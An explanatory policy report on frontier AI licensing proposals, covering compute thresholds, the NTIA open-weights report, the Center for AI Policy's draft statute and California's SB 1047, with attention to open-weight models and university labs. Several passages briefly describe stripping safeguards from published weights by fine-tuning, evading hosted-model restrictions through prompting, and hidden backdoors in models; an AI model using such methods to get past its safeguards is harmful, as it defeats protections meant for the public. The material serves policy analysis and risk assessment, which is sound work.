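# How frontier AI licensing proposals treat open-weight models and academic developers

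## What a licence can attach to, and why published weights and universities are difficult cases

Frontier AI licensing proposals would require a developer to get official permission before training, releasing or exporting the most capable general-purpose AI models. Most laws identify these frontier models by the amount of computing used to train them. The idea reached a wide public in May 2023, when OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, asked the US Congress for an agency that would license work above a certain scale of capabilities and could revoke the licence, as Brookings' *Licensing AI is not the answer* (2024) recounts. Such proposals suit a company that keeps its model on its own servers and sells access to it better than they suit a developer that publishes the trained model for anyone to download and change, or a university or nonprofit without a company's revenue or legal staff.

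### Licences and their neighbours

A licence is official permission that someone must hold before starting an activity, and that an authority can refuse, make conditional or withdraw. The Brookings essay, by a former chairman of the US Federal Communications Commission, says a licence both excludes anyone who doesn't hold one and imposes duties on the holder. For example, the English Parliament began to license alehouses in 1552 to make publicans answer for disorder on the premises. American administrative law uses the word more loosely. The *Administrative Procedure Act*, in the National Archives' text, also counts a registration, a charter and even a statutory exemption as a "license", so calling a scheme a licence does not establish whether a developer has to wait for a decision.

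Under simple registration, the developer tells an authority that it or its model exists. The authority cannot refuse, so the developer does not have to wait for permission. Reporting duties require the developer to disclose more, sometimes before training starts. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) sketches how these duties could be strengthened in stages: companies first notify the government of a planned training run, later have to submit a risk assessment, and eventually have to wait for approval, as rocket launch operators do. Only the final stage is a licence. An audit, in which outsiders examine the developer's work, becomes part of a licence if permission depends on the result.

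Liability applies after harm has occurred, when a court makes someone pay for it. Smith (2024) explains in *Licensing Frontier AI Development* that supporters of licensing worry some harms from advanced AI could be too severe for a rule that applies only afterwards. Governments may also hold emergency powers to stop an activity that was previously lawful. In *Governing AI R&D*, Mark and Scher (2025) contrast these powers with what they call approval regulation, which tries to prevent the emergency far in advance.

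A developer may need permission at several points. In Smith's example, Microsoft would hold a licence for its data centre, and OpenAI would hold one licence to train a model there and another to deploy it. A legislature could also require a single licence at the outset, or only a deployment licence that includes a review of how the developer trained the model. Mark and Scher place the approval points at training, at the release of a model's weights, and at access through an API, the interface other software uses to send requests to a hosted model.

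### The developer, the model or the compute

Suppose two universities run a nonprofit lab, Larkfield, on $40 million a year. Larkfield trains a language model with 200 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that determine a model's output) on 10 trillion tokens (fragments of text). It uses a publicly funded supercomputer and posts the model online.

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. For standard language models a rule of thumb puts it at 6 × parameters × tokens: for every token, about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four to work out the correction. Larkfield's model therefore takes

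6 × (2 × 10^11) × (1 × 10^13) = 1.2 × 10^25 operations.

That is slightly above the 10^25 threshold in the European Union's AI Act and about an eighth of the 10^26 threshold in President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI. Whether Larkfield needs permission depends on what the rule regulates.

An entity-based rule applies to a developer according to its revenue, staff or spending. Larkfield is too small to meet any threshold meant for large companies, so it will stay exempt whatever it trains until its budget grows. For a large company, the rule covers everything it does, including work on models that it never releases. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, favour this design partly because some risks lie outside any single model, such as those that depend on how a developer guards its algorithmic secrets. They suggest a trigger such as annual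 spending on AI research or computing. Ordinary business measures would work poorly. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), an expert study requested by the state's governor, observes that a head-count rule may class OpenAI and Anthropic as small, and could cover huge firms from other industries that are only trying out AI.

A model-based rule applies to the model, whoever made it. Larkfield's model is covered if the compute threshold is 10^25 but not if it is 10^26. The trigger could also be a capability, such as the score on a test of finding software vulnerabilities. However, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* notes that a developer can estimate compute before training, while it learns test results only once there is a model to test, and the model's effect on the public only after deployment. A capability score can therefore determine who needs permission to release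 a model, but not who needs permission to begin training one. Because the rule applies to the model, it also needs a way to decide whether a copy altered by someone else still counts as the same model.

Compute-based licensing attaches the permission to the training run or to the machines, so the applicant might be the supercomputing centre rather than Larkfield. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes chips that would carry out very large training runs only with a cryptographic licence from some authority. The licence would expire, so the authority could withdraw permission by not renewing it. Once training is over, a rule about large runs has little left to regulate. A firm that downloads Larkfield's model and trains it further on 100 million tokens uses about 1.2 × 10^20 operations, a hundred-thousandth of the original amount. A stricter version of the hardware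 scheme, requiring a current licence for any general use of the chip, could cover people who only run the model, provided they run it on such chips.

Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, judged training compute the most suitable metric then available for identifying models that deserve scrutiny, because it correlates with capability and risk. A few months later OpenAI released o1, which improves its answers by computing for longer when a user asks a question. Training compute does not include that extra computation. Ball and Ramakrishnan point to the smaller o1-mini, which outperformed many frontier models at coding and mathematics but was almost certainly trained with fewer than 10^26 operations. They add that a regulator would have to decide how to count, for example, the computation used to generate artificial training text or the part of a failed run that the developer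 repeats. Compute can still serve as an early filter, but these problems weigh against using it alone, which *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* also advises against.

Actual rules combine these triggers. California's SB 53, a transparency law rather than a licensing law, covers anyone who trains a model with more than 10^26 operations and adds duties for those with annual revenue above $500 million, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). If Larkfield trained a model with ten times the compute, it would have the basic duties but not the additional ones. The EU's threshold of 10^25 operations is also only a default, and the regulator may consider other factors, such as test results and the number of business users.

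### What happens when a developer publishes the weights

A model's weights are its trained parameters. An open-weight model is one whose weights others can download, run and modify, whether or not the developer also publishes its code and training data. An open-source model comes with terms that allow free use, study, change and sharing, and laws differ on what else the developer must publish. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that Meta's Llama models usually do not count as open source, because their terms are restrictive and Meta has not released the training code. The terms a developer sets for its users are also called licences, but the licences at issue in AI regulation are permissions the state gives to developers.

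First, a developer cannot recall model weights once it has published them. Sites such as Hugging Face can take a model down, which hinders casual users, but anyone who already has the file can pass it on. The French company Mistral AI released Mixtral 8x7B over BitTorrent, a file-sharing protocol with no central operator. If a government withdrew Larkfield's licence a month after publication, the lab would have to stop work, but anyone with a copy of the model could keep running it.

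The developer also cannot see how people use the model, because they run it on their own machines. This is an advantage for a hospital that does not want to send patient records to an outside company, for example, but it also means that Larkfield cannot close an account or make anyone install a corrected version.

Once a model's weights are published, users can remove its safeguards. Further training (fine-tuning) costs far less than building a model and can undo the training that made it refuse harmful requests, and users can simply leave out any filter the developer supplied with it. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), a document from the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, cites evidence that fine-tuning on harmless, commonly used data can also weaken safeguards by accident. Few people need the skill to remove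 safeguards deliberately, since one capable team can post a stripped version for everyone else. However, the document notes that the largest open models take substantial hardware and expertise to run and modify, which concentrates the risk among well-resourced actors. Users regularly get around the restrictions on hosted models through prompting too, but the providers can watch for this and respond.

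Finally, other parties take over roles that a single company used to fill. One firm fine-tunes the model, which makes the firm a downstream modifier and its version a derivative model. Another builds the model into a product, and a third hosts it. Tse and colleagues and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* both describe responsibility for harm from a modified version as unsettled. *Responsibility follows control* (Buytaert, 2026) proposes dividing the duties according to who can still change the outcome. The developer would be responsible for testing and the release decision, the distributor for checking a file's origin and integrity, the product builder for permissions and deployment, and the user for deliberate misuse. This division is workable where those parties are identifiable companies, but it is less useful against an anonymous modifier abroad.

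### Duties that need control, and duties that can be met before release

Many proposed licence conditions assume that the developer still runs the model. Smith, for example, suggests that licence holders could monitor the inputs and outputs of deployed models for dangerous behaviour. Larkfield could not comply with that condition, and a licence that included it would in effect prohibit open weights, even if its text never mentioned them.

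| Duty | Hosted model | Published weights |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor use | The provider can examine requests and answers | The developer cannot see copies on other machines |
| Shut down or recall | The provider switches off access | Existing copies keep working |
| Limit access | The provider checks customers and closes accounts | The developer can vet the first downloaders, but not those who receive copies from them |
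| Detect incidents | The provider has its own logs | The developer depends on users, hosts and researchers |
| Test for dangerous capabilities | Before release and throughout deployment | Before release, including tests on deliberately modified versions |
| Document the model | Before release, with later updates | Before release, with later updates that users may ignore |
| Decide whether the risk is acceptable | The provider can reverse the decision | The decision is final for every copy already downloaded |

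Any developer can meet the duties in the last three rows, but they are more demanding for one that publishes weights. Tse and colleagues argue that such a developer has to assess the most capability a well-resourced outsider could get from the model by fine-tuning, and should treat the model as dangerous at a lower level of capability than if it were behind an API. They recommend filtering hazardous material out of the training data, since users cannot reactivate what a model never learned, though someone can still supply the missing information later. They also favour release in stages. Z.AI released its own GLM-5.3 first to vetted security partners, then to a wider group and to API customers, and published the weights only after the safety evaluations. This is a developer's account of its own conduct, but it shows that a release can have several stages before the irreversible step of publishing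 the weights.

Incident reporting falls between the two groups. Larkfield cannot detect incidents itself, but it can pass on what others tell it. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* recommends combining mandatory reports from developers with voluntary ones from users, and suggests that sites hosting models could publish download and usage figures.

### Marginal risk and the American report of 2024

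How much refusing a licence would achieve depends on what people can already obtain elsewhere. A release's marginal risk is the risk it adds beyond what closed models, existing open models and other tools already make possible. *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024) examined open weights in these terms. The report came from the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the US Commerce Department, and followed from Biden's executive order.

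NTIA counts a risk as marginal only if it is greater with open weights than with closed ones and greater than the risk from other technology, such as search engines or smaller AI models. The risk must also go beyond what already published weights allow, because a restriction can do little about those. If Larkfield's model wrote fraudulent emails no better than a dozen models already online, its release would add almost no marginal risk of email fraud. NTIA did not treat the existence of equally unsafe models as an excuse for publishing another.

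In July 2024 the agency found too little evidence to show either that restrictions were warranted or that they never would be. It advised the government not to restrict open weights at that time, but to collect evidence, compare it with set thresholds and act if the risks grew. It reasoned in part that no model at the time, open or closed, gave more help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons than material on the internet did.

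That finding concerns the models of mid-2024. President Trump revoked the executive order in January 2025, and *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) notes that developers of closed models have reported approaching critical risk thresholds. NTIA treated the abilities of closed models as an early sign of what open models would soon do, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* put the gap between the two at less than a year. Under NTIA's own method, the 2024 finding therefore needs new evidence before anyone relies on it today.

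The concept has weaknesses that better data would not fix. Researchers can study only models that exist, so, as NTIA conceded, the evidence for restricting a release may arrive after the release. The baseline also shifts with each release. If ten releases in a row each raised total risk by 10%, each might look acceptable compared with the one before, but total risk would end up about 2.6 times its starting level.

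### How universities and nonprofits differ

The clearest difference between large AI companies and universities is money. Leading models cost hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, while academic models use far less compute. A licence application that occupies three lawyers for half a year would be a serious expense for Larkfield, though a minor one for a large company.

Publication is another difficulty. NTIA observes that open resources are the norm in academia because researchers build on one another's work. In the United States, requiring a licence to publish may also raise constitutional objections. Mark and Scher describe the case of Daniel Bernstein, who developed an encryption program as an academic project in the 1990s and argued that export licensing left him unable to teach it or present it at conferences. A federal district court agreed that the rules restrained his speech,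 though the litigation left no binding precedent. Mark and Scher expect the courts to protect academic AI research and the algorithms behind a model, but probably not its weights.

University labs also recruit students from many countries. Under US export rules, sharing controlled technology with a foreign national inside the country can count as an export, so a control on weights could apply within a single research group. Many academic labs train on shared public machines. According to an analysis by the California State Assembly, California's SB 53 set up a consortium to plan one, CalCompute, for research and safety testing. A licence for hardware would make the operator of such a machine responsible for compliance by many unrelated groups. If each run needed a licence, a lab may lose its run if its allotted months on the machine pass while it waits for a decision.

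Licensing could also affect universities as users of other people's models. Some research on how models work internally requires direct access to the weights, which academics mostly get from companies that publish them. A rule that led those companies to stop publishing weights would deprive universities of research material even if they never had to apply for a licence themselves.

A research exemption frees research activity or academic institutions from some or all duties. It would relieve labs like Larkfield of much of the expense. But if it also covered publication, a company could download Larkfield's weights the day they were published and build a commercial product on a model that no authority had reviewed.

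## Licensing the model: the 2023 proposals and the Center for AI Policy's draft law

Four proposals shaped the American licensing debate in 2023. Each would have required permission for the most capable models, but none specified what a university or a developer that publishes weights would have to do to get it. In 2024, the Center for AI Policy, a research and advocacy group in Washington, tried to supply the details in a full draft statute.

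### The 2023 proposals

Sam Altman asked a Senate subcommittee for a licensing agency on 16 May 2023. According to the transcript in Digital Watch's *Oversight of AI* (2023), he said a new law should not stop innovation by smaller companies, open-source models and researchers working at a smaller scale, though some rules might still apply to them. He wanted licensing for later systems, closer to artificial general intelligence (AI that could do most intellectual work as well as people can), and did not think the models of the day required it. He preferred to identify those systems by their capabilities, with training compute as an easier substitute. This would spare small open models, but it leaves unclear how to treat an open model that reaches the threshold.

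BigDATAwire's *Altman’s Suggestion for AI Licenses Draws Mixed Response* (2023) reported that some observers disdained the idea and others applauded it. OpenAI's position has since changed. When Altman returned to the Senate in May 2025, he warned against ill-considered rules that would slow American AI down, according to Fortune (2025). In June 2026 the company published a plan for mandatory federal evaluation of frontier models. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Markup Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) points out that the evaluator could not block a release, so the plan is not a licence under the definitions used here.

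Nine days after the 2023 hearing, Microsoft published *Governing AI: A Blueprint for the Future*, which proposed licences for highly capable models. Developers would have to give advance notice of large training runs, test models before release and continue to monitor them afterwards. The models could run only in licensed data centres. A developer that publishes weights cannot meet that condition, because other people choose where to run their copies. For universities, Microsoft recommended publicly funded computing and wider access to models, which would help them use AI but would not reduce the cost of a licence.

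Senators Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, announced a framework on 8 September, as Inside Privacy (2023) reported. The short text from Blumenthal's office would require companies to register with an independent oversight body if they develop "sophisticated general-purpose A.I. models (e.g., GPT-4)" or models for high-risk uses such as facial recognition. To hold a licence, a company would need programmes for risk management, testing before deployment, data governance and reporting of adverse incidents. The body could audit applicants.

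The framework has no compute threshold and no clause on open weights. Since it refers to "companies", it is unclear whether a university that trained such a model would need a licence. It treats researchers as outside evaluators, and developers would have to give them the data needed to assess a model's performance. The senators also wanted export controls and other restrictions to limit the transfer of advanced models to China, Russia and other adversaries. This provision has the most direct consequence for open weights, because people in those countries can download a public file as easily as anyone else.

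*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, July 2023) made the most developed argument for licensing. Its 24 contributors included academics and staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, though not all of them endorsed every claim. The paper described two possible licences. A developer would get a deployment licence by showing that it complied with a set of safety standards, much as a drug company must test a medicine before selling it. A development licence would come earlier, because thieves can steal a model, and companies can use it internally, before its release. Its conditions could include protection against theft and a risk assessment before training.

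The paper's precedents for licensing development include experimental aircraft, which need a special certificate before anyone may test them in the United States. Another is the Federal Select Agent Program, which requires most people who hold certain dangerous pathogens and toxins to register, follow handling rules and submit to inspections. It applies to university laboratories as well as companies. Anderljung and colleagues did not propose a research exemption, but they asked governments to keep burdens low for developers with few resources and suggested subsidies for smaller organisations. They thought licensing was warranted only for the highest-risk activities and might be excessive for the models of 2023. They mentioned training runs of about 10^26 operations, probably more than anyone had used by then, as a first way to identify the relevant models.

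They wanted developers to delay the open release of potentially dangerous models until safe deployment was "demonstrably feasible", as security researchers delay announcing a software flaw until the affected company has a fix. They called open-sourcing a potential public good, in part because it lets academics study larger models than they could build. But they also described how fast models spread. In February 2023 Meta gave approved researchers access to the weights of LLaMA, a large language model, and within a week users had posted them on several websites. The next month, a Stanford team spent less than $600 to create Alpaca, a version of LLaMA fine-tuned on the outputs of an OpenAI model to imitate ChatGPT. The team soon took Alpaca offline over concerns about cost and safety, but left the code and instructions public. Later research suggested that this method does not match the larger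 model's abilities, so Alpaca is better evidence of how cheaply people can modify a model than of how cheaply they can reproduce a frontier model's abilities.

Jason Matheny, the head of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, supported licensing and was more direct about open weights. Anderljung and colleagues quote him as wanting the government to be able to rule that tools above a certain size and capability "can't be freely shared around the world".

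### From a broad definition to a draft statute

In *Strengths of Hawley and Blumenthal's Framework*, the Center for AI Policy backed the senators' plan to license models like GPT-4 and their controls on the spread of advanced AI. Earlier, at its launch in August 2023, the group had defined frontier AI so broadly that its proposed agency would have regulated Llama 2, whose weights Meta had released the month before. Developers of open models objected that many people already had the weights, and that a model roughly as capable as the free version of ChatGPT was nowhere near causing a catastrophe.

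The group's draft of April 2024 is narrower. The largest Llama 2 model has 70 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on 2 trillion tokens, so it took about

6 × (7 × 10^10) × (2 × 10^12) = 8.4 × 10^23 operations.

This is just below 10^24, the compute threshold at which the draft's duties begin. The draft also exempts existing systems and treats registration separately from permits, so a model that crosses the threshold does not automatically need a permit.

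The Center for AI Policy's *Release* (2024) presents the Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024 as model legislation, a template for members of Congress to adapt. Zvi Mowshowitz's *RTFB* (2024) goes through the draft section by section and quotes its main definitions. The draft would create a new agency, the Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Administration, and sort AI systems into four tiers.

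| Tier | Which systems | What the developer owes |
|---|---|---|
| Low concern | Initially, those that used less than 10^24 operations in the final training run | Nothing |
| Medium concern | Initially, those at or above 10^24 operations that do not meet the test for a higher tier | Registration of the training plan and monthly testing |
| High concern | Those with a capability that could pose major security risks, or with capabilities at or very near the frontier | Permits for hardware, training, weights and deployment |
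| Extremely high concern | The agency would write the definition within 12 months | The agency would write the deployment rules within 30 months |

The developer of a medium-concern system registers who will train it, where, for what purpose and with what maximum amount of compute, along with its final scores on benchmarks the agency chooses. Mowshowitz found it odd to require scores before training. The developer tests the system again each month. If it reaches 80% on any benchmark listed in the draft, the developer must report this and stop training, because the system now counts as high concern.

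For the top tier, the agency would consider whether a system's architecture is fundamentally safe, whether there is mathematical proof that the system is robustly aligned (reliably behaves as intended), and whether it is inherently unable to help with weapons of mass destruction. No developer could have supplied such a proof in 2024, so the rules would in effect have banned top-tier models, whether hosted or open.

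### How the permits would work

A high-concern system needs four separate permits. The hardware permit covers one collection of machines, and the training permit covers one planned system with the features declared in advance. The weights permit allows someone to possess one set of weights, and the deployment permit covers the final version for a specific set of users. A substantial change to the model or its users requires a new application.

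For each application, the agency would randomly select three officials, whom the draft calls AI Judges. They would have 60 days to review it, with help from private technical evaluators. They could approve it, refuse it, ask for revisions or attach conditions, such as outside audits, penetration tests of the developer's systems, limits on compute, watermarks in the output or compulsory insurance. An applicant who lost could appeal to a fixed board, which may consider the matter afresh, and then to the courts.

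The panel would score each application against criteria that the agency updates at least once a year. Some of these cover the applicant's resources, reputation, plan for insurance, and record of forecasting what its models will be able to do. A nonprofit with one previous model would be at a disadvantage to a large company on all of these, even if its new model were safer. thezvi supports most of the draft's core ideas but worries that so much discretion would let officials favour insiders and exclude newcomers, and would prefer more fixed requirements.

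The fast track is an application form of less than two pages for specialised systems. The draft's examples are systems that drive cars, plan routes, make recommendations, catch fraud, forecast the weather or the economy, find mineral deposits, search the web or generate images. A university group with a large weather model could therefore file the short form. A group with a general-purpose language model could not rely on any of these examples, even if it only wanted to study how such models work. Mowshowitz points out that a developer may also get around a test based on purpose by describing a broadly capable model as a tool for one narrow job.

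The draft offers academics little other relief. It exempts research and open-source applicants from the application fee and mentions support for small business. However, the evidence, security and legal work for four applications would cost more than the fee, and the waiver does not cover it.

A subsection of the draft on open-source models would require the agency to weigh their risks and benefits fairly, including the risk that a dangerous system might be "difficult or impossible to remove from the market" and the value of voluntary, collaborative and transparent development. The agency could not automatically decide for or against such models. The draft assigns no weights to these considerations. The Center for AI Policy's *U.S. Open-Source AI Governance* gives a more specific list of what an open-source policy should take into account: transparency, faster technological progress, a wider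 distribution of power, Chinese misuse of American models, hidden backdoors in Chinese models, and the effect on the global balance of power. A permit panel could judge some of these from evidence about a single model, but the balance of power depends on many releases by many developers.

Developers are liable under the draft whether or not they have a permit. It imposes a duty of care and strict liability, with an exception for honest error. Strict liability means that a victim need not prove carelessness. Liability is also joint and several, so a victim may recover the whole loss from any one responsible party. The draft explicitly rules out open-source publication as a defence. It also sets criminal penalties, including 10 to 25 years in prison for offences such as training a model after the agency has refused a permit.

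### One open release under the draft

Larkfield, the imaginary university lab, plans to train its model with 1.2 × 10^25 operations. This is 12 times the draft's compute threshold, so the lab has to register its plan before it starts. Whether it also needs permits depends on the model's capabilities and how they compare with those of other models. In April 2024, a model trained with this much compute might have been near the frontier and therefore in the high tier. A few years later, the same model might stay in the medium tier, provided it had no dangerous capabilities.

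Suppose the model scores 82% on one of the listed benchmarks in the second month. Larkfield would have to stop and apply. The supercomputing centre would naturally be the one to apply for the hardware permit, and it would have to show how it checks its customers and protects its machines from hackers and thieves. Larkfield would apply for permission to train, specifying the most capable model it intends to build, why that model would be safe, its theory of how the model's abilities will develop, and what it will do if the theory is wrong. If the centre gave the lab the machine for six months, a 60-day review would take up a third of that time.

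The next permit covers possession of the weights. The criteria include knowing customers' real identities, preventing theft and limiting access to people with the proper permits. Larkfield can meet these criteria only while the weights stay on its own servers.

For the deployment permit, Larkfield can test whether the model would help someone make a biological weapon or break into computers, and whether it could copy itself or speed up AI research. It can run these tests on versions it has deliberately modified. The remaining criteria are harder. The panel wants evidence that the model is robustly aligned, along with plans to trace it, keep it out of countries without adequate AI safety laws, prevent later changes from making it more dangerous, and monitor it and shut it down. By thezvi's count, an open-weight model fails five of the draft's eight original deployment criteria, including alignment,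 because users can train it away.

The open-source subsection still allows the panel to approve a release. If it approves Larkfield's, someone could download the model, fine-tune it and post the result. That person would have made a substantial change and would appear to need their own permits, since using or improving a frontier model without one is a misdemeanour punishable by six months to a year in jail. A broad deployment permit might cover ordinary users, but it is less clear that it would cover a student who retrains the model for a thesis. The draft needs a rule for these people, because an open release is meant to let them make such changes without asking permission.

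Larkfield must still meet its permit's requirements, such as incident reports and insurance, and it can still be sued. Criminals might, for example, strip the safeguards from a copy and use it in an attack on hospitals that causes $200 million in damage. If the police never identify them and a court holds Larkfield partly responsible, the hospitals could claim the full amount from the lab, five times its annual budget. An insurer would have to set a premium for misuse by people neither it nor the lab can identify. Liability and insurance could therefore rule out open release for a nonprofit before any panel met.

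The draft also gives the president emergency powers to suspend permits, seize weights and halt frontier AI work for up to a year. In response to such an order, Larkfield could take down its own copy of the weights and stop training. The felony for ignoring an emergency order covers people who fail to take steps within their power, so the lab would not be guilty merely because copies remained elsewhere.

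### Whether a licence amounts to a ban

Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the AI research and teaching group fast.ai, objected to model licences in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023), an essay responding to Anderljung and colleagues. He argued that a trained model is a general-purpose tool, like a computer, and that its developer cannot guarantee nobody will misuse it because harm depends on how people use it. If the law required such a guarantee, a developer could comply only by keeping the model to itself and selling a restricted service. Such a law would effectively ban open release, even without a clause prohibiting it, and leave full access to the strongest models with a few companies and governments. Howard thought this concentration of power was a greater danger than open models, and wanted governments to regulate uses of AI instead.

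Mowshowitz, who favours licensing, agrees with much of this reasoning. He argues that if officials took the draft's criteria seriously, a high-concern model with open weights would have to be illegal, and he thinks it should be. Both therefore expect a strict model licence to prohibit open release above the threshold. They disagree about how dangerous models above the threshold would be, and changing the application procedure cannot settle that disagreement.

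Supporters can reply that most models fall below the threshold. Under the draft, a lab could train a 7-billion-parameter model on 20 trillion tokens and publish it without any obligation to the agency. Licensing would therefore not end open AI research as a whole, but it would affect the best open models. In July 2024 Meta published the weights of its largest Llama 3.1 model, which has 405 billion parameters and took about 3.8 × 10^25 operations to train. The model was close to the frontier then, so the draft would have required permits for it. That same month NTIA, the Commerce Department agency, advised against restricting open weights, so the draft would have imposed restrictions earlier than the government's own assessment of the evidence supported.

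The thresholds could also become outdated, so the draft requires the agency to review the high-concern thresholds every September and correct any that are inadequate. Mowshowitz would also require the agency to check whether each threshold is still necessary, since otherwise the review could keep bringing models under the rules without releasing any.

The panel could instead accept that a developer cannot control later use, drop the criteria about monitoring and recall for open releases, and require the developer to show how much harm a skilled person could do with the model after removing its safeguards. OpenAI ran a test of this kind before it published the weights of its gpt-oss models in 2025. Its researchers fine-tuned a model to make it as capable as possible at dangerous biology and hacking, then compared it with other models. In biology, they found that an existing open-weight model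 already scored at or near the same level, and concluded that the release might add a small amount of risk. On one biology test, the version with its safeguards intact scored zero because it refused to answer, which shows that testing an unmodified model reveals little about what people could do with its published weights.

OpenAI made that release decision itself, but a licensing panel could require the same evidence and have outsiders check it. Larkfield would then have a condition it could meet before publication. The test would still be expensive for a small lab, which would need biologists, security specialists and computing time to attack its own model. Subsidising the test would help a small lab more than waiving its application fee.

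Such a test cannot cover everything people will later learn to do with a model. Anderljung and colleagues describe how users have improved models after release by fine-tuning them, prompting them to reason step by step, and connecting them to search engines and other tools. A panel could allow for this by refusing models that come close to a dangerous level, but it would need to decide how large a safety margin to require. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), which proposes tying the openness of a release to its assessed risk, says developers and governments still have no commonly adopted standard for when to release advanced models openly. The Center for AI Policy's successor draft, the Responsible AI Act of 2025, would require testing of advanced systems. In *Model Legislation* (2025), the group called the draft ambitious relative to what Congress was discussing.

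Licensing based on such tests would still ban the open release of models that fail them, while a hosted model with the same abilities might get a permit. That difference is easier to justify if the government can show that the particular model poses a serious marginal risk than if it refuses a licence because the developer cannot recall the model. Anthropic's framework, published eight days after OpenAI's 2026 plan, raises the same issue. According to the Institute for Security and Technology, it would let the government block or reverse the deployment of models that fail its tests. Only the power to block would matter for open weights, because their release cannot be reversed.

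Howard's alternative, regulating uses, would deal with many ordinary harms but not the rare catastrophic ones that licensing is meant to prevent. Hospitals and banks already answer to regulators who can set rules for how they use AI. Anderljung and colleagues point out that criminals and hostile governments do not, and that nobody can predict everyone who will use a general-purpose model.

In the United States, a requirement to get a licence before publishing a model would also have to survive a constitutional challenge. Will Duffield of the Cato Institute, a libertarian research organisation, called the 2024 draft an "abjectly unconstitutional system of prior restraint", meaning a requirement to get official approval before speaking. Mark and Scher also classify restrictions on open release as a prior restraint imposed by an agency, though they doubt that the First Amendment protects the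 weights themselves. If a court did treat publishing weights as speech, the permit procedure would matter a great deal. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a case about film censorship, the Supreme Court required the censor to decide quickly and bear the burden of proof, and required prompt review by a court. The draft has a 60-day limit and a right of appeal, but it makes the applicant prove that the model is safe enough to release.

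## California's vetoed SB 1047 and responsibility for modified models

The California Legislature passed SB 1047 in August 2024, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it a month later. The bill would have put safety duties on the developers of very large models and let the state's Attorney General sue those who neglected them. It was not a licensing bill, because developers would not have needed official approval before training or releasing a model. The dispute over it produced the most detailed public argument about who is responsible for a published model after someone else has changed it, a question the Center for AI Policy's draft had left open.

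The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, in its analysis *SB 1047* (2024), denied that the bill created a "state-sponsored licensing regime". The final text supports this, since a developer could have sent the Attorney General its first statement of compliance up to 30 days after releasing a model. The committee's own version of June 2024 came closest to a licence, because from 2028 a developer would have needed a certificate from an accredited private auditor before using or releasing a covered model. The final bill kept yearly audits but dropped the certificate.

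### How the text changed

Senator Scott Wiener, a Democrat from San Francisco, introduced the bill on 7 February 2024. His first version, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations and any others likely to perform as well. Before training, a developer would have had to determine whether it could reasonably rule out a "hazardous capability", one that would make certain disasters significantly easier to cause. These included the use of mass-casualty weapons and cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that did at least $500 million of damage. The developer would also have had to consider abilities that would appear only after experts fine-tuned the model.

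Under the bill, a developer that could rule out these risks could make a "positive safety determination", which freed it from most other duties. Otherwise, the developer had to protect the weights from theft, be able to shut the model down and follow a written safety protocol. Before release, it also needed reasonable safeguards to stop anyone from causing a disaster with the model or a derivative.

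Two definitions made this difficult for anyone who published weights. The bill defined a derivative as any copy of a model, modified or not, and set no limit on the modification. A model's creator would still have had the duties even if someone else had trained the published model for ten times as long as the creator had. The bill defined "full shutdown" as stopping the model and all its copies and derivatives on computers in the possession of "a person", which left unclear whose computers counted.

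Amendments in the spring renamed the safety determination a "limited duty exemption" and made it optional. A developer could claim it before training if the new model would be no more capable than one that already had the exemption. In *SB 1047 Is Weakened*, Zvi Mowshowitz valued this clause because it spared developers behind the frontier. The California Chamber of Commerce called it a catch-22, arguing that a developer would have to certify a model before it existed and so could never train one. This overstated the problem, because the bill also let a developer train under the full duties and claim the exemption after testing. The committee still found the clause confusing and removed it in June, so even the developer of a large but harmless open model would have had to complete the full risk assessment.

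The other main changes narrowed the bill:

| Version | Models covered | When a modifier becomes responsible | What the developer must be able to shut down |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2024 | Over 10^26 operations, or similar performance | Never | All copies and derivatives held by "a person" |
| Early June | Over 10^26 operations and over $100 million | Above 25% of the original training compute | Copies held by the original developer or a computing cluster |
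| Committee version, June | Unchanged | At 3 × 10^25 operations | The model, and derivatives the developer controls |
| Final, August | Unchanged | At 3 × 10^25 operations, if the cost exceeds $10 million | Only models and derivatives the developer controls |

Mowshowitz welcomed the 25% rule but regretted the cost test, because computing gets cheaper. He cited a rough estimate by Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, that 10^26 operations cost about $70 million. At that price a developer could use about 1.4 × 10^26 operations before reaching $100 million, and more each year as prices fell.

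The committee also closed a loophole in the June text, which exempted derivatives from most duties regardless of who had made them. A developer could have copied its own model to other machines and called the copy a derivative.

Wiener made the last large set of changes on 15 August. Nathan Calvin explained them in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* for the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, one of the bill's sponsors (in California, outside groups that promote a bill). Developers would have to take "reasonable care", the usual standard in negligence cases, instead of giving "reasonable assurance" of safety. Wiener also removed the penalty of perjury and a planned regulatory office, and limited civil penalties against developers to violations that caused harm or an imminent threat. The Assembly passed the amended bill by 48 votes to 16 and the Senate by 30 to 9, according to Bustamante,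 writing for the European Audiovisual Observatory.

### What the final bill required

The enrolled bill, the text that both houses had approved, is the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024). Until 2027 it would have covered two kinds of model:

- a model trained with more than 10^26 operations, at a cost above $100 million
- a model made by fine-tuning a covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations, at a cost above $10 million

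Developers would have calculated both costs from average cloud-computing prices, so a university with free computing time on a public machine would have had to count that time at its market value. From 2027, a state agency could have changed the compute figures, but the dollar amounts would have been adjusted only for inflation.

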